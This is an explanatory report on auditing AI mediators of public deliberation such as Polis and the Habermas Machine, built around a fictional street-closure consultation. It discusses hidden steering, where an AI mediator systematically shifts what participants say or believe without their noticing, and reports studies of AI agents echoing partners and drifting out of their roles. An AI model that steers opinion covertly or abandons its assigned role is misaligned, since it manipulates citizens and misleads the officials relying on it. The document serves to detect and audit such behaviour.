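# Auditing AI Systems That Mediate Public Deliberation and Consensus

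## What AI does in public deliberation and what an audit has to establish

In public deliberation, members of the public weigh reasons and evidence on a policy question, normally in discussion with each other, before a government decides it. Deliberation gives people time and information before asking for their views, whereas an ordinary opinion poll records whatever views they hold on the day.

Governments use several formats to consult the public. In a public consultation, a ministry or council publishes a question or draft plan and anyone may comment, though commenters often never read each other's submissions. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence and argue, typically over several days, before writing recommendations. A deliberative poll, which the Stanford scholar James Fishkin developed, also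 starts with a random sample. Organisers survey the participants, give them balanced briefings, bring them together for a long weekend of small-group discussion, and then survey them again.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected more than 800 cases of deliberation by representative panels since 1971, according to its *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). These panels tend to be small. Organizers of an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, sent 12,500 invitations and seated 30 people. Consultations, by contrast, can draw too many responses to analyze quickly. The British government runs about 600 a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months to analyze, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve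 and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* (2026).

### The trilemma

These practical troubles reflect a tension that Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Democratic reformers want political equality, mass participation and deliberation, but with familiar institutions, pursuing any two routinely undermines the third. A panel drawn by lot gives everyone the same chance of a seat and lets its members think hard, but it leaves out nearly the whole population. Open public meetings let anyone come and argue, but the people who come are unrepresentative. A national vote counts everybody equally and lets millions take part, but each voter has little reason to study the issue when theirs is one vote among so many.

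Fishkin's proposed solution, developed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would receive a stipend to deliberate in gatherings of 500, split into groups of about a dozen. Holding it online would cost far less but would still require moderators for hundreds of thousands of small groups, so Fishkin and a Stanford engineering team have been developing an automated moderator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same trilemma to argue for the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground in seconds where human mediators need minutes.

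In both proposals, AI relieves a shortage of skilled labour but does not address voters' lack of incentive, so Deliberation Day includes a holiday and a stipend. AI also changes the scale of possible harm, because a bad human moderator spoils the discussion at only one table, while a biased automated moderator can push every table in the country the same way.

### What governments use AI for

Actual practice is more modest. The two OECD texts above are chapters of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 study that the OECD produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that partly funded it. The study draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and distinguishes nine uses of AI.

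| Use | What the tool does | A case from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Information development | Drafts texts and images, adapts them for different readers | Swindon, UK: Easy Read versions of council documents |
| Sense-making | Sorts, clusters and summarises contributions | Cambridge, UK: comments on a neighbourhood design code |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | Conference on the Future of Europe: 24 languages |
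| Transcription | Turns speech into text and text into speech | Lugano, Switzerland: about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles |
| Virtual assistance | Answers questions about how to take part | Bogotá: the chatbot Chatico |
| Moderation | Filters spam, hate speech and fake contributions | Slovak president's office: social media accounts |
| Facilitation | Shares out speaking time, looks for common ground | Chile: 514 people discussing pensions and healthcare |
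| Simulation | Pictures what a policy would look like | Helsinki: three central streets closed to cars in summer |
| Architecture | Arranges a whole platform around constructive exchange | Finland: over 18,000 people on the platform Polis |

Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation appeared most often among the 50 cases. The OECD warns against generalising from these cases and describes most adoption as ad hoc or in pilot form, so they show which tools exist but are poor evidence of how common each one is.

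Some uses can also influence opinion much more than others. A chatbot that gives the closing date of a consultation has almost no opportunity to do so, while an AI mediator has far more. An AI mediator is an AI system that edits, summarises, facilitates or drafts on behalf of people who are exchanging views through it. One that joins a live discussion to ask questions, recap or prompt is called a facilitator. One that drafts may produce a group statement, which is a text meant to express what the participants can jointly endorse.

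### Mill Street

The council of a fictional city is considering banning cars from Mill Street, a shopping street with a school at one end. It opens a website where residents post short statements and vote on each other's. A language model summarises longer comments for the councillors, and residents can press a button to get a suggested rewrite of a draft before posting it. Some residents join small online groups with an AI facilitator. At the end, an AI mediator drafts a group statement, which the councillors read before they vote. A private company runs the system under contract, and the company and the council together are its operator. Some residents distrust the result, and the city appoints an outside auditor.

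The voting website works like Polis, an open-source platform that dates from 2012. Polis does not need a language model, but it belongs among the AI mediators because it selects which statements each person sees and what picture of opinion they get back. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes such platforms as a loop. They collect ideas and people's attitudes to them, then display a picture of the whole, and people respond to that picture with new ideas. A distortion in one round can therefore shape what people write in the next. Grossi complains that researchers have almost entirely skipped the question of which algorithms should run these platforms.

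The Polis algorithm is simple enough to follow by hand. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), written in part by the system's developers, describes a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, in which an agree vote counts +1, a disagree vote −1 and a pass 0. If a participant never saw a statement, Polis fills in the average vote on it. It drops participants with fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible, then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups, and Polis keeps the division with the tightest and best separated groups.

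To find consensus, Polis estimates for each group the chance that a member agrees with a statement, as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), and multiplies the results across groups, so strong disagreement in one group is enough to give a statement a low score. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, intends this as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, but its *Group Informed Consensus* also warns that the score can vary significantly with how the groups are drawn. The table illustrates this with invented votes from Mill Street. Group A has 98 voters and group B has 48, and the last column gives the score if the algorithm instead divides B into 18 shopkeepers and 30 others.

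| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Score, two groups | Agree among shopkeepers / others in B | Score, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street at weekends only" | 89 | 31 | 0.58 | 3 / 28 | 0.16 |
| "Let vans deliver before ten" | 74 | 34 | 0.53 | 13 / 21 | 0.36 |

The weekend closure is the city's leading point of consensus when voters are divided into two groups, but it falls well behind the delivery vans with three groups, even though the votes are the same.

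The groups Polis finds in real conversations are hard to check. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recomputed the number of groups from the final votes of 112 Polis conversations and matched the number Polis had reported in only 70 of them. Polis starts each calculation from where the previous one stopped, so the result depends on the order of events, and the public data files omit that history. Gelauff does not claim that his numbers are better. An auditor can easily verify the consensus arithmetic once the groups are given, but the groups themselves may be harder to verify.

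### Stance, directional bias and steering

Stance is how far a person, text or AI agent supports or opposes one stated proposition, here "The city should close Mill Street to cars". *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) scores a text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner et al., 2026), which studies debating AI agents, uses a scale from −1 to 1.

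Yang and colleagues note that their single stance score does not capture partial agreement on sub-issues, trust in a speaker or trade-offs between values, so two agents can share a score for different reasons. Residents can too. For example, a parent worried about the school gate and a café owner who wants tables outside may both have a score of 0.8. If an edit replaced the parent's reason with the café owner's, the score would stay the same, and an audit of stance alone would not detect the change.

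Directional bias is a tendency of an AI's output to move the expressed stance towards one side of an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues measure it as the stance of the edited text minus the stance of the original, averaged over many texts. Suppose the Mill Street button changes a comment at 0.2 to 0.35 and a comment at 0.8 to 0.65. Both comments become milder, but the average change is zero, so the button has no directional bias. If an auditor instead tests it on four comments at 0.8 and one at 0.2, the average change is −0.09, and the same button seems biased against closure. To distinguish directional bias from softening, an auditor needs equal numbers of texts from both sides, which is how Tsirtsis and colleagues balanced their samples. The auditor should still report both figures, because if four in five commenters favour closure, the softened page does look less favourable to it than what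 they wrote.

Steering is a systematic shift that the AI mediator causes in what participants say, believe or decide. It is hidden when nobody tells participants about it and they cannot easily notice it. Biased text may steer no one, for example if residents reject every edit the button offers. A platform can also steer people without changing any text, by showing some statements more often than others.

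### Where steering comes from

One source is the operator's design, which includes both the software and the choices of whoever sets up the consultation. In the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements before anyone voted. They can also reject statements that participants submit, and Polis does not tell the participant. The software also favours some statements over others, because it chooses which to show at random but with unequal weights. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and divide the groups equally well. If everyone agreed with one and everyone disagreed with the other, Polis's formula gives the first 121 times the weight of the second. None of this has to be malicious or even deliberate. Gelauff reports that from March 2025 to July 2026 a bug switched the weighting off and gave all statements an equal chance of being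 shown.

The underlying language model may have tendencies that no operator asked for. Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning, and all nine introduced directional biases. But when the same researchers examined the feature on the social network X that explains posts to readers, they found a lean towards the pro-life side on abortion and traced it to one guideline in X's instructions. The two kinds of bias look similar but need different remedies, so Mill Street's auditor would have to test the sources separately, first changing the instructions while keeping the same model, then changing the model while keeping the same instructions.

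Insincere participants can also exploit a mediator that works exactly as intended. A parking company might submit 300 generated comments against the closure, and an accurate summary would repeat the company's case. Exaggeration is subtler. Tessler and colleagues point out that a system that adds up the strength of people's preferences may reward anyone who dramatically overstates theirs, and they treat this as a reason to use rankings instead. Testing the model for bias would not detect either problem, so the auditor has to examine who took part and the rule that combines their views.

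### Two things called a belief model

A belief model is an explicit record of a stance together with the rule that updates it. The term covers two quite different objects.

The record may belong to an AI agent. In the Belief Engine of Yang and colleagues, a program outside the language model stores the agent's stance as a number, updates it by a fixed rule as arguments come in, and passes it to the language model, which writes accordingly. If the council used such an agent to play a shopkeeper in a trial debate, the auditor could look up which arguments changed its stance. A transcript alone would not show whether the agent had accepted an argument, echoed its opponent or drifted out of its role. The auditor could use the record to explain the agent's behavior, but not as evidence of how real shopkeepers think.

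The record may instead be the AI's prediction of what a participant thinks. The Habermas Machine's personalised reward model predicts how much a given person would like a given statement, and the system uses these predictions to pick the statement a group sees. Such a prediction can be false, and an auditor can check it by asking the person. Polis makes a cruder prediction by assuming that whoever submits a statement agrees with it, and it records an agree vote for them. Gelauff estimated submitters' real stances from their other votes and predicted that they disagreed with their own statement in 1,289 of 6,980 cases (18.5%). These estimates can also be wrong, but people do submit statements for reasons other than agreeing with them.

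### Compared with what

A finding of bias or steering is a claim about a difference, so the auditor needs a baseline to compare with the AI-mediated result. Fishkin's favourite example, a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, shows why. Support for moving state pensions into private investment funds fell from 69% before the deliberation to 29% after it. The poll took place years before Stanford's automated moderator existed. If an AI had facilitated those groups, a careless auditor would have attributed the 40-point drop to it, even though discussion and information can produce such a drop by themselves.

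The natural baseline for an edited comment is the original text. It is precise and easy to obtain, but it doesn't show what readers went on to believe.

To learn whether the AI changed a decision, the auditor needs comparable groups that discussed Mill Street without it, preferably with residents randomly assigned to groups with or without the AI. The comparison groups may have a human mediator or none, and this choice determines what the audit tests. A comparison with human-mediated groups tests whether the AI does worse than the person it replaces, who may also have leanings.

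A deliberative poll on the closure could serve as a third baseline. Fishkin claims that the method reveals what the public would think under good conditions. That makes it attractive as a standard for the whole consultation, but poorly suited to isolating the AI's effect. If the website reports 60% for closure and the poll 45%, the gap may come from differences in who visited the website. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also disputes the standard, objecting that citizens who took no part have no reason to defer to the changed opinions of those who did. Fishkin answers that a city must act on some majority, and that a majority that has thought about the question has the better claim. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, but should not present the poll's figure as the correct answer.

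### The auditor's questions

The order of the work matters because an auditor can conclude little from a lean in the improve button without knowing how many comments passed through it, and a shift in residents' decisions is hard to attribute to any cause until the earlier steps are clear. For Mill Street, the questions are as follows.

1. What happened to a resident's comment at each step on its way to the council, and who controlled the settings there?
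2. Where an AI agent expressed a stance on the closure, what made that stance change?
3. Do the summaries, and the questions residents had to answer, represent what residents think, including small groups such as the shopkeepers?
4. Do the AI's edits and explanations lean towards closing the street or towards keeping the cars?
5. Did residents decide or believe anything different from what they would have without the AI?
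6. Which records would allow someone outside the council and the company to check the answers so far?
7. Who can compel the operator to hand those records over, and who can correct the result or set it aside?

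## Mapping where a consensus-writing system can tilt the result

Suppose the company that runs the Mill Street consultation drafts the group statement with a system built like the Habermas Machine. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind developed the original and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberative democracy. The developers described it in *Science* in 2024, in enough detail for an auditor to list its steps. A session on one question takes about 15 minutes.

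1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short paragraph on the question.
2. A language model, the generative model, turns these paragraphs into a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. The personalised reward model, also a language model, predicts each member's ranking of the candidates from that member's paragraph.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the winner, or the top few.
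5. Members rank the statements they receive, and then write critiques of the one that comes out on top.
6. The generative model writes new candidates from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the system again predicts rankings and selects.
7. Members rank the revised statements, and finally choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Members never talk to each other. Every final statement has passed through a simulated election, in which the reward model predicts each member's vote, and usually through a real election as well.

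| Step | What could tilt the result | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Wording that presumes an answer | All drafts, and who rejected which |
| Private opinions | Who takes part, and who writes insincerely | Invitations, response rates, original texts |
| Candidate statements | Every candidate favours one side | All candidates, including discarded ones, with the model version and instructions |
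| Predicted rankings | The model misjudges some kinds of people | Predicted rankings beside real ones |
| Aggregation | The choice of voting rule | The rule, with the date the operator fixed it, and all the rankings |
| Critiques and revision | Only dissatisfied members write; the model ignores a critique | All critiques, and reruns with one critique removed |
| Final vote | Two machine-written options and no way to refuse both | The ballot as members saw it, with votes and abstentions |

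Complete records of a single run can still mislead. The generative model picks its words partly at random, so repeated runs on the same opinions will produce different sets of candidates. An operator could run the system ten times, publish the version it likes best and give the auditor a complete log of only that run. The log therefore has to number every run, including unused ones.

### When the model fills in a ballot wrongly

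Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the machine, removed parts of it one at a time and report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. An error in the simulated election can therefore have a large effect on the result.

On Mill Street, five residents write opinions, and two candidate statements lead. Statement A would close the street during school hours, while statement B would keep it open and slow the traffic. The company has set the system to return only the winner.

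| Resident | Opinion, in short | Predicted choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | The crossing is dangerous at half past eight | A | A |
| Café owner | I want tables outside | A | A |
| Pensioner | My husband drove a taxi and I like cars, but I no longer dare to cross | B | A |
| Florist | My customers collect by car | B | B |
| Commuter | The detour would cost me ten minutes | B | B |

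The residents prefer statement A to statement B by 3 to 2. The model wrongly predicts that the pensioner will side with the motorist, so B wins the simulated election by 3 to 2 and the residents never see A. The auditor can't detect this error from the published statement, but finds it by asking the five residents to rank both statements and comparing their rankings with the predictions.

Such errors change the winner more often when the group is more evenly divided. Suppose the model correctly predicts a resident's choice between two statements four times in five, and that its errors are independent. If five residents split 3 to 2, the less popular statement wins about 35% of the time. If they split 4 to 1, it wins 15% of the time, and if they are unanimous, the statement nobody prefers still wins 6% of the time. A model that is reasonably accurate on average can therefore be unreliable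 on the questions that divide residents most evenly.

Errors that fall mostly on one side will tilt the result, whereas random errors should roughly cancel out over many groups. An overall accuracy figure can hide this tilt. Suppose the auditor collects real choices from 400 residents, of whom 200 prefer A and 200 prefer B, and the model is wrong about 44 of A's supporters and 20 of B's. Its accuracy is 84%, but it has turned an even split into 44% for A and 56% for B. The auditor should therefore break the errors down by side and by kind of participant.

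Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may be less accurate for people who belong to underrepresented groups, write in non-standard English or struggle to articulate their views. The developers trained the machine with 2,110 people from a British crowdsourcing platform, too few of whom were over 65. The machine later performed equally well with a demographically representative sample, but its average performance could be good even if its predictions for the oldest participants were poor. Tessler and colleagues call for targeted tests of subgroups.

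The comparison also has to cover statements that residents didn't see. A live system collects real rankings only for candidates that survive the simulated election, so it has none for a candidate that was wrongly discarded. The auditor can fill this gap by asking some residents to rank the candidates that narrowly lost, along with a random selection of discarded ones.

Changing the model requires a new comparison. The developers' reward model was built on Chinchilla, a relatively small and old language model, yet it predicted people's rankings better than a large, state-of-the-art model that had no special training for the task. The developers attribute this to its training on people's actual rankings. The result dates from 2024 and today's models may do better, but the company on Mill Street can't assume that a stronger general model will better predict what the pensioner wants.

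Operators could reduce these errors before an audit. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings that the model predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes immediately. The pensioner would presumably have noticed the mistake within seconds. Tessler and colleagues also suggest having the system ask clarifying questions when it cannot predict a participant's preferences with confidence.

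### When every candidate leans the same way

The result can be tilted even when the predictions are perfect. In another group, the residents have stances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, where 1 is fully for closure. The generative model writes eight candidates with stances from 0.6 to 0.85, all accepting some form of closure. The three opponents rank the mildest candidate first, a closure during school hours, and it wins by 3 to 2. The group therefore ends up with a statement in favour of a closure, although most of its members oppose one. An auditor who compares the predicted rankings with the real ones finds no mistake, and a recount gives the same winner.

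To find the fault, the auditor has to examine all the candidates, including those that lost. A direct test is to add a new candidate. If the auditor writes "Keep the street open and pay for a crossing guard at the school", and the three opponents rank it above everything the machine offered, then the group's choice depended on what was missing from the list.

A further test shows whether the lean comes from the generative model or from what residents wrote. The auditor replaces each opinion with an opposite one of similar length and tone, then reruns the model many times. Candidates that clustered between 0.6 and 0.85 should then cluster between 0.15 and 0.4. If they stay above 0.5, the model or its instructions favour closure. The test is approximate because arguments, such as a child's fear of traffic, rarely have exact opposites.

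Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine's developers prevented exact duplicates among the candidate statements but did nothing else to ensure variety. They would like the set to mirror the distribution of opinions in the group, while individual candidates try out different compromises. They admit that this is hard to measure, since good common ground is often an idea that nobody in the group had proposed. If the candidates' average stance differs from the residents' average, that is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove bias.

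The number of candidates also matters. If each of the model's drafts has a one in ten chance of proposing to keep the street open, the chance that none does is 66% with four candidates but only 3% with 32. An operator who lowers the number to save money may unintentionally remove a position from the ballot.

The choice of question can also tilt the result. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines how the developers chose their questions. A language model generated questions from examples the developers had written, and the developers then deleted those they thought likely to provoke offensive or extremist comments. One of their examples asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" taxes on corporations. Palomo Hernández objects that "further" can imply that taxes have already gone up a lot. He concedes that the questions are not strictly part of the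 machine, which could work just as well on questions that participants choose. For Mill Street, the audit would therefore also cover how the council drafts its question. "Should the city make Mill Street safe for children?" would draw different opinions from "Should the city close Mill Street to cars?", and the rest of the process would depend on those opinions.

### The same rankings, different winners

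Even with a balanced list and accurate predictions, someone still has to choose a counting method. The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other wins. Sometimes no statement does, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then looks at chains of victories leading from one statement to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

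The voting rule can change which statement wins even when people's rankings stay the same. For example, five residents rank three statements. Three residents put full closure first, then weekend closure, then no closure. The other two put weekend closure first, then no closure, then full closure. Full closure beats each alternative by 3 to 2, so it wins under the Schulze method. A points system that gives two points for a first place and one for a second picks weekend closure, by 7 points to 6. A rule that protects the least satisfied resident also picks weekend closure, because nobody puts it last. Under the Schulze method, the statement chosen as the group's common ground can therefore be one that two in five people like least.

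In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg point out that different procedures can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs, and that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects (quoted in Pearce, *What if everybody argued at the same time?*). According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT, they worry that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand such design choices. A resident who believes the system found the town's common ground will judge the result differently from one who knows that another way of counting would have produced a different text.

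Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, adds in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who consider AI neutral may examine its statements less critically. He also asks whether people would judge identical statements differently if they came from a machine rather than a human. An auditor could test this by showing residents the same statement under randomly assigned labels, "drafted by AI" or "drafted by a mediator". Planting a mistake in the text and counting how many residents in each group notice it would help.

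Tessler and colleagues offer a partial answer. They want operators to explain the system clearly and let participants inspect how it interprets their preferences, and they regard the explicit voting rule as a transparent setting that a community can adjust to fit its own idea of fairness. An explicit rule does help, because if the council simply asked a chatbot to write down what residents agree on, there would be no ballots to recount. But a recount can only confirm that the company applied its rule correctly. The council still has to choose the rule, and it should do so before anyone submits an opinion, because choosing it afterwards could let the council pick the winner.

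Palomo Hernández goes further and argues that the machine has a utilitarian idea of fairness built in, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. The evidence for this comes from a 2022 predecessor, which averaged predicted approval scores across the group. Its developers also tried a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member. The 2024 machine combines rankings instead, so the charge fits it poorly. His broader claim that every such rule embodies a view of fairness is correct.

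In larger groups, the way participants are divided can also tilt the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. They argue that residents could check the statements at every level, which is much easier than checking one text against 1,000 opinions. But if the choice at each level is between two statements and six out of ten votes decide it, a statement can win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes this very unlikely, so the auditor should ask to see how the company assigned residents to tables.

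### What the 2024 experiments found

The developers tested the machine with 5,734 participants in the UK, in groups of up to five. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. External judges also rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and perceived fairness. The mediators came from the same pool as the participants and had no training for the role, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the machine would perform against a professional.

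The developers also measured how much weight the statements gave to majority and minority opinions. They used embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. After the initial round, the statements weighted each side in proportion to its size. After the critiques, they gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

One plausible reason is that satisfied members have little to criticise, while a dissenter writes a full paragraph of demands. Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the council wants. It may welcome a statement that takes pains to accommodate the lone florist, but the four residents who outnumber her could fairly complain if half the text concerns her deliveries. The auditor should report the weights before and after the critiques and leave that judgment to the council. (Whether summaries leave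 minorities out is a separate test.)

An auditor can test the effect of an individual critique by removing it and running the revision again. Zaghouani proposes a system that uses this method to trace each clause of a statement to its sources. The software would split the statement into short clauses, score how similar each is to every contribution, and regenerate the text without the likely sources. If a clause disappears, the removed contribution probably caused it. Residents could look up what their comment influenced, or ask where a clause came from and receive an answer with a stated margin of uncertainty. Zaghouani has not yet tested the system.

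The wording of the Mill Street text changes from run to run even when the input stays the same, so the auditor needs many runs with the florist's critique and many without it. If the baker made the same point, removing only the florist's critique may change nothing even though the point shaped the text, so the auditor would have to remove both critiques.

Participants' own positions moved too. Groups were less divided after the sessions, which did not happen when participants exchanged views without a mediator. In the representative sample, separate groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. Good arguments could explain this, since the same argument may persuade people in many groups. A bias in the machine could also explain it, because every group used the same one.

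The developers therefore tested whether bias in the machine's statements was related to changes in participants' beliefs. Tessler and colleagues report no statistical relationship. This is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that people moved towards whichever side a statement favoured.

The test has limits that matter for Mill Street. It can find a relationship only if the statements differ in how biased they are. Suppose every group received a statement 0.10 too favourable to closure and moved 0.05 towards closure in response. The test would find no relationship because the groups would not differ, even though the machine had shifted opinion across the whole town. If nearly all the statements were balanced, the test would also reveal little about the effect of a strongly biased one. The result also comes from the developers' own model, with their instructions, on national questions,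 so a company with a different model needs its own test, ideally one that randomly assigns groups statements with different leanings.

Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and most of the time they felt that they had influenced the outcome. These reports reflect well on the experience of using the machine, but they are weak evidence against hidden steering, which people by definition don't notice.

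### Agreement as a goal

Some critics would object even to an unbiased system. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and a system that optimises for consensus may undermine their autonomy in working out what they think.

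Palomo Hernández makes a similar case against the design. He argues that the machine has worked only if it produces a final statement, so it cannot end by finding that two positions are irreconcilable. Participants write opinions and evaluate texts at a few set points, but never have to defend a view against someone who disagrees. He concludes that argument between peers cannot explain their changes of mind, and that the machine has imposed a potential agreement on them. Sætra also objects that the experiments did not measure trust or mutual respect, which he considers essential to democratic deliberation.

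Tessler and colleagues reply to part of this by defining common ground more broadly, to include propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A group statement could list where residents agree and disagree, and so set the agenda for the next discussion. They argue that the machine only makes proposals, which people remain free to criticise or reject. They grant that private sessions lack the trust and empathy of meeting in person, but note that participants may speak more freely when nobody is watching.

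Palomo Hernández's conclusion about imposed agreement seems too strong, because participants did encounter other people's reasons, though only through the machine's text, and could criticise that text before the final vote. His point about compulsory agreement is harder to dismiss, because the definition Tessler and colleagues offer describes what such a system could write. The tested version selected the statements people were most likely to endorse, and a vague sentence about "balancing everyone's needs" may well win more support than an honest report of a split. Tessler and colleagues themselves fear that larger groups could end up with short, bland statements.

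Without taking a side in the philosophy, an auditor can check whether any candidate statement recorded a disagreement, how it fared, and whether residents could vote to have no statement. If 40% of them would have chosen "we do not agree", but the ballot offered only two versions of a compromise, the councillors ought to know that before they read the winning statement.

### Participants who overstate or misreport their views

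Suppose a mediator adds up approval scores. Three residents score the weekend closure 7 out of 10 and the open street 5, while two score the closure 4 and the open street 6. The closure wins by 29 points to 27. If one of the two opponents exaggerates and scores the closure 0 and the open street 10, the open street wins by 31 to 25. If the mediator used rankings instead, exaggerating would not help this resident, who already ranks the open street first. The closure would still win by 3 to 2.

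A ranking gives this protection but also discards real differences in intensity. A florist who may lose the shop and a commuter who faces a slightly longer drive each cast one ballot. Spang and Coeckelbergh press this objection in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, another letter responding to the *Science* article. The council could give more weight to people with more at stake, but it would need a way to establish the stakes other than asking people how much they care.

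Nor do rankings stop people from misreporting the order of their preferences. With seven residents and three options, it can work like this.

| Residents | Real ranking | Ranking they report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Open street, weekend closure, full closure | Open street, full closure, weekend closure |
| 2 | Weekend closure, open street, full closure | The same |
| 2 | Full closure, weekend closure, open street | The same |

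If everyone is honest, weekend closure wins, because it beats the open street by 4 to 3 and full closure by 5 to 2. If the three people who prefer the open street falsely rank weekend closure last, full closure beats weekend closure by 5 to 2, the open street beats full closure by 5 to 2, and weekend closure still beats the open street by 4 to 3. No option now beats both others. Under the Schulze method, the chain from the open street through full closure to weekend closure has a strength of 5, while weekend closure's direct win over the open street has a strength of 4. The open street therefore wins, and the three get the result they wanted by lying about their preferences.

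No voting rule removes the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from rankings of three or more options. Under any such rule, if every option can win and no single voter always decides, then in some situation a voter can do better by misreporting their ranking. *Deliberative Democracy and Incompatibilities of Choice Norms* finds deliberation a less plausible remedy for this difficulty than for some other paradoxes of voting, even though discussion tends to bring people's preferences closer to a common scale, such as from an open street to a fully closed one.

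The false ballots in the example look odd because they rank the street fully open first, fully closed second, and the middle option last. An auditor can count such rankings and check whether they arrive in clusters. But some people sincerely rank the options this way because they think the city should do the job properly or leave it alone, so an odd ranking can't prove bad faith.

Residents can't directly misreport a ranking in the Habermas Machine's simulated election, because the reward model predicts it from what they write, but they can still write a misleading paragraph. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere input, and that some people may learn to manipulate it through repeated use even if they don't understand how it works. The correction screen that would have helped the pensioner would also make manipulation easier, because residents could use it to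 replace accurate predictions with false ones. The operator should keep both the original prediction and the correction.

Vehement writing could influence the candidate statements before residents vote on them. Each resident gets one ballot, but no rule ensures that each opinion has equal influence on the candidates. The auditor can test this by rewriting one resident's paragraph in much stronger language, with the same position and reasons, and generating the candidates again several hundred times. If they move towards that resident's position, the system is giving extra weight to vehement language.

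## Using an explicit belief model to trace why an AI's stance changed

Before the Mill Street consultation opens, the council rehearses it with AI agents. One agent plays the café owner, who wants the street closed so she can put tables outside, and another plays the florist, whose shop depends on deliveries. After several rounds, the café owner's agent, which began in favour of the closure, is slightly against it. The councillors conclude that the argument about deliveries must be powerful, since even the café owner gave way to it, but they may be wrong, and they can't tell from the transcript.

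### What a transcript leaves open

The agent may have changed its stance because it accepted an argument, echoed its opponent or drifted out of its role, but the cause may also lie outside the conversation. Yang and colleagues point out that someone may have changed the agent's prompt, or the software may have retrieved different material from the agent's memory. Any of these could produce the line "I hadn't thought about the deliveries".

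Echoing, in which an AI agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner, is common enough to worry about. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents and found rates of up to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. The problem grew as conversations passed about seven turns. Long exchanges also shift the positions of agents that have no assigned role. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questioned GPT-5 before and after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and found that 54.7% of its stated positions had changed. That figure doesn't identify which sentence, if any, caused the changes.

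An AI can change its answer without hearing an opposing view. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of the model GPT-4o and selected the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, always starting from its own first answer. Copies changed their answers 37% of the time when they were only asked to reconsider, 47% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Someone who saw only the last condition would credit the discussion with changing half the answers, although more than a third change without it. The rate without discussion ranged from 12% to 74% across the three models tested on these questions, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

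The council could borrow this design. Suppose it reruns the café owner's agent 100 times under each condition from the same point in the debate. The agent turns against the closure in 35 runs when asked to think again, in 40 when told the florist's position, and in 45 when given her reasons. Her reasons then account for little of the change, since they add only five runs to the result for her position alone. But the reruns only show how often the agent changes its stance under each condition, so the council would still not know why it did so in the debate it watched.

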